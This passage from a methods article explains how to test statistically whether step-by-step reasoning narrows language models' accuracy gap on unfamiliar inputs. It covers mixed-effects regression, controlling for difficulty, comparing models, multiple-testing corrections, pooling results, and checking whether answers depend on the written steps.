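In log odds, b₂ is the gain from steps on familiar inputs and b₂ + b₃ is the gain on unfamiliar ones. The interaction, b₃, is the difference between these gains. It is positive when steps helped more on unfamiliar inputs, so its sign is the reverse of D's. The random effect qᵢ accounts for some questions being harder than others. A regression that combines random effects with fixed terms such as b₃ is called a mixed-effects regression.

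Without the question term, OLMo's formula accuracies give a b₂ of 2.87 and a b₃ of −1.24. The factor by which step-by-step reasoning multiplied the odds of a correct answer was therefore 0.29 times as large for rare formulas as for familiar ones.

Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, show how to run such a test, although they test retrieval rather than chain of thought. They had each of two versions of GPT-2 look up similar passages in its training text, then mixed what came next in those passages into its predictions. The models had to give the grammatical sentence in each pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, and the pairs used either common or rare words.

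Before retrieval, rare words lowered the log odds of a right answer by 1.52. Retrieval closed about a third of that gap (interaction 0.52, standard error 0.10, p < 0.001) and had no detectable effect on pairs with common words (−0.04, p = 0.62). Plain accuracy showed the same pattern. For the smaller model, the interval for the gain was 11.5 to 16.6 points on rare words and −3.0 to +0.4 points on common ones.

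In one comparison, whether retrieval helped more with rare or common words depends on the measure. On sentences with relative clauses, it raised the larger model's accuracy from 41% to 70% with rare words and from 89% to 95% with common ones. The gain in percentage points was far larger with rare words, but retrieval removed a slightly larger share of the errors with common words (54.5% against 49.2%). Liu and Kim warn that the share of errors removed can mislead when accuracy is close to 100%.

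The gain also varied between types of grammar. With rare words, the larger model gained 29 points on relative clauses but only 5 on questions with words such as "who" and "what". The regression lets each type of grammar have its own difficulty but assumes that retrieval helps them all equally. Barr, Levy and colleagues found in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* that results generalise best when the regression includes all the random variation that the design justifies. Here, that would mean letting the benefit of retrieval vary between types of grammar too. With only three types, this change would probably widen the uncertainty about any fourth.

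A study of chains of thought could use the same regression, with reasoning steps in place of retrieval. The regression should let the effect of steps vary between questions and kinds of task if the findings are meant to apply to tasks outside the study.

### Separating familiarity from difficulty

A significant interaction shows that step-by-step reasoning helped one set of questions more than another, but not that familiarity was the reason. OLMo's rare inputs also had larger numbers, longer lists or base-2 arithmetic, and step-by-step reasoning tends to help more on problems that take several steps to solve.

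One solution is to add a measure of difficulty, H, to the regression, along with its own interaction with steps:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁U + b₂S + b₃(U × S) + b₄H + b₅(H × S) + qᵢ.

With both H and H × S included, b₃ compares familiar and unfamiliar questions of equal difficulty. H × S is needed as well as H because steps may help more on hard questions.

The effects of familiarity and difficulty can be separated only if some familiar questions are hard and some unfamiliar ones are easy. The counting task meets that condition, since it has lists of 50 apples and pears as well as lists of 10 rare fruits. Li and colleagues could compare common and rare fruits at each length instead of putting long lists and rare fruits in one group. The base-2 problems don't meet the condition, because every one is both unfamiliar and in a different number system.

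H also has to be measured independently of the model, for example by the length of a list or the number of carries in a sum. The model's own accuracy can't serve as H because familiarity already affects it. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by matching the questions in advance, for example by changing only the names in a passage or giving XOR a new name.

### When models disagree

Suppose D is −10 points for one model and −4 for another, each with a standard error of 4. The result is significant for the first model and not for the second, but this doesn't show that steps narrow the gap in only one of them. The two estimates differ by 6 points, with a standard error of √(4² + 4²) = 5.7, and chance could easily produce a difference that size. To claim that the models differ, researchers have to test the difference directly. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues audited neuroscience papers for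 this common mistake in 2011, and Scientifically Sound's *Confused interactions* (2019) reports that articles in top journals contained it.

Opposite signs can also be due to chance. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap in 23 comparisons and widened it in 19. If each comparison were a coin flip, a split at least that uneven would happen about 64% of the time. But some individual changes are too large to dismiss as chance. GPT-4's gap on the SET game shrank by 40 points, and with 100 questions per cell the standard error would be about 6 points. So the nearly even split probably includes a few real effects in both directions among many small or uncertain ones.

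Testing many tasks creates false alarms. With 42 independent tests at the usual 5% level and no real effect in any of them, there is an 88% chance that at least one will look significant. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each D would then have to be about 3.2 standard errors from zero, instead of 2. GPT-4's SET result would pass easily, but most of the others would not.

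Pooling can help when several studies are each too small. In the example with two models, the average D is −7 with a standard error of 2.8, which is more precise than the estimate from either model alone. Pooling makes sense if the comparisons use the same treatment, scale and kind of unfamiliarity, and if the results vary no more than expected from sampling error. Musawi and Lu's three cipher shifts meet these conditions reasonably well, since all three were tested with the same model and pair of prompts.

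Pooling GPT-4's results on SET and on placing objects in a room would make little sense, because the gap shrank by 40 points on SET and grew by 24 on object placement. The average of −8 describes neither result. When results vary this much, researchers should estimate how widely D varies between tasks and try to explain why. Models that answer the same questions or come from the same family also tend to make the same mistakes, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten independent experiments.

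### Prompting, training and effort

Studies that seem to contradict each other may have tested different treatments.

| Treatment | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The prompt asks the model to write steps | OLMo 2 on formulas |
| Reasoning training | The model's parameters | DeepSeek-V3 and R1 on ciphers |
| Reasoning effort | How much a reasoning model writes | GPT-OSS-20B on invented passages |

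Comparing prompts comes closest to isolating the effect of the written steps, because the same model answers with and without them. The comparison works best when the two prompts are otherwise alike, with solved examples in both or in neither.

Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one mixes the effect of written steps with other effects of training, unless researchers test both models with and without the steps. If R1 beat V3 on rare codes even when neither model wrote out steps, the steps could not fully explain R1's advantage.

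Raising the reasoning effort keeps the parameters fixed but usually starts from a model that already reasons a little. The full effect of reasoning is the sum of two parts:

D(none to high) = D(none to low) + D(low to high).

Going from direct answers to a few steps could have the opposite effect from going from a few steps to thousands. The first change might help a model apply an unfamiliar rule, while the second might lead it back to a familiar answer. An experiment that begins at low effort measures only the second change. GPT-4's improvement on SET and Qwen's decline on altered puzzles are compatible because GPT-4 went from direct answers to ordinary step-by-step reasoning, while Qwen went from ordinary reasoning to much longer reasoning.

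Nwadike and colleagues recommend stopping the model at several token limits and reporting its accuracy at each. They also suggest averaging those accuracies into one number, but the whole curve is more informative about the effect of familiarity. In Jang and colleagues' test, Qwen3-32B averaged 52.2% on the original AIME problems and 39.2% on the altered ones, counting the run without a limit as the last point. The average gap was 13 points, but along the curve it went from 22.8 points in favor of the altered problems to 43.2 points in favor of the originals.

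### Measuring the process as well as the answer

All of these methods measure accuracy, which can't settle whether a model relied on remembered patterns. Nwadike and colleagues rank evidence about reasoning by how much of the process it tests. The weakest kind gives only final scores. The next includes the written steps but doesn't check them, and stronger evidence checks whether each step is correct. For that they propose two measures:

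- The step validity rate is the share of steps that are correct, averaged over all chains.
- The verified solution rate is the share of chains in which every step is correct.

A chain with one mistake in five steps scores 80% if the measure is the share of correct steps, and zero if every step must be correct. Comparing these scores with final-answer accuracy can show whether a performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs arises in the steps or after them, as it did when GPT-4 decoded ciphers.

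However, correct steps don't prove that a model worked anything out. It could have simply recalled that 7 × 2 = 14, and the step would still pass any check. The answer may also depend little on the steps. Nwadike and colleagues cite experiments by Lanham and colleagues in which models often gave the same answer after researchers shortened their reasoning or added mistakes to it. They see this as a reason to test whether answers depend on the steps, rather than to ignore the steps.

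One test of whether a model uses its written steps is to change a step and see whether the answer changes as it should. Researchers could adapt this test to measure reliance on familiar patterns by comparing familiar and rare inputs. For a familiar formula such as 220 + 23 − 80, they could change the first result from 243 to 253 and let the model continue. If the model uses the written step, it should answer 173. If it answers 163, it may have remembered the result, or it may have noticed and corrected the mistake. For a rarer formula such as 2437 + 270 − 897, they could change 2707 to 2717 and check whether the model answers 1820 instead of 1810. If the model followed the altered step much more often on rare formulas, that would suggest that it depends more on its written steps when it can't remember the answer.

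This test is hard to interpret on its own because the model may silently correct itself. Russin and colleagues' method is more direct because it erases a remembered ordering from inside the model and leaves the written problem intact. But researchers need access to the model's parameters and must first find where the model stores the ordering.
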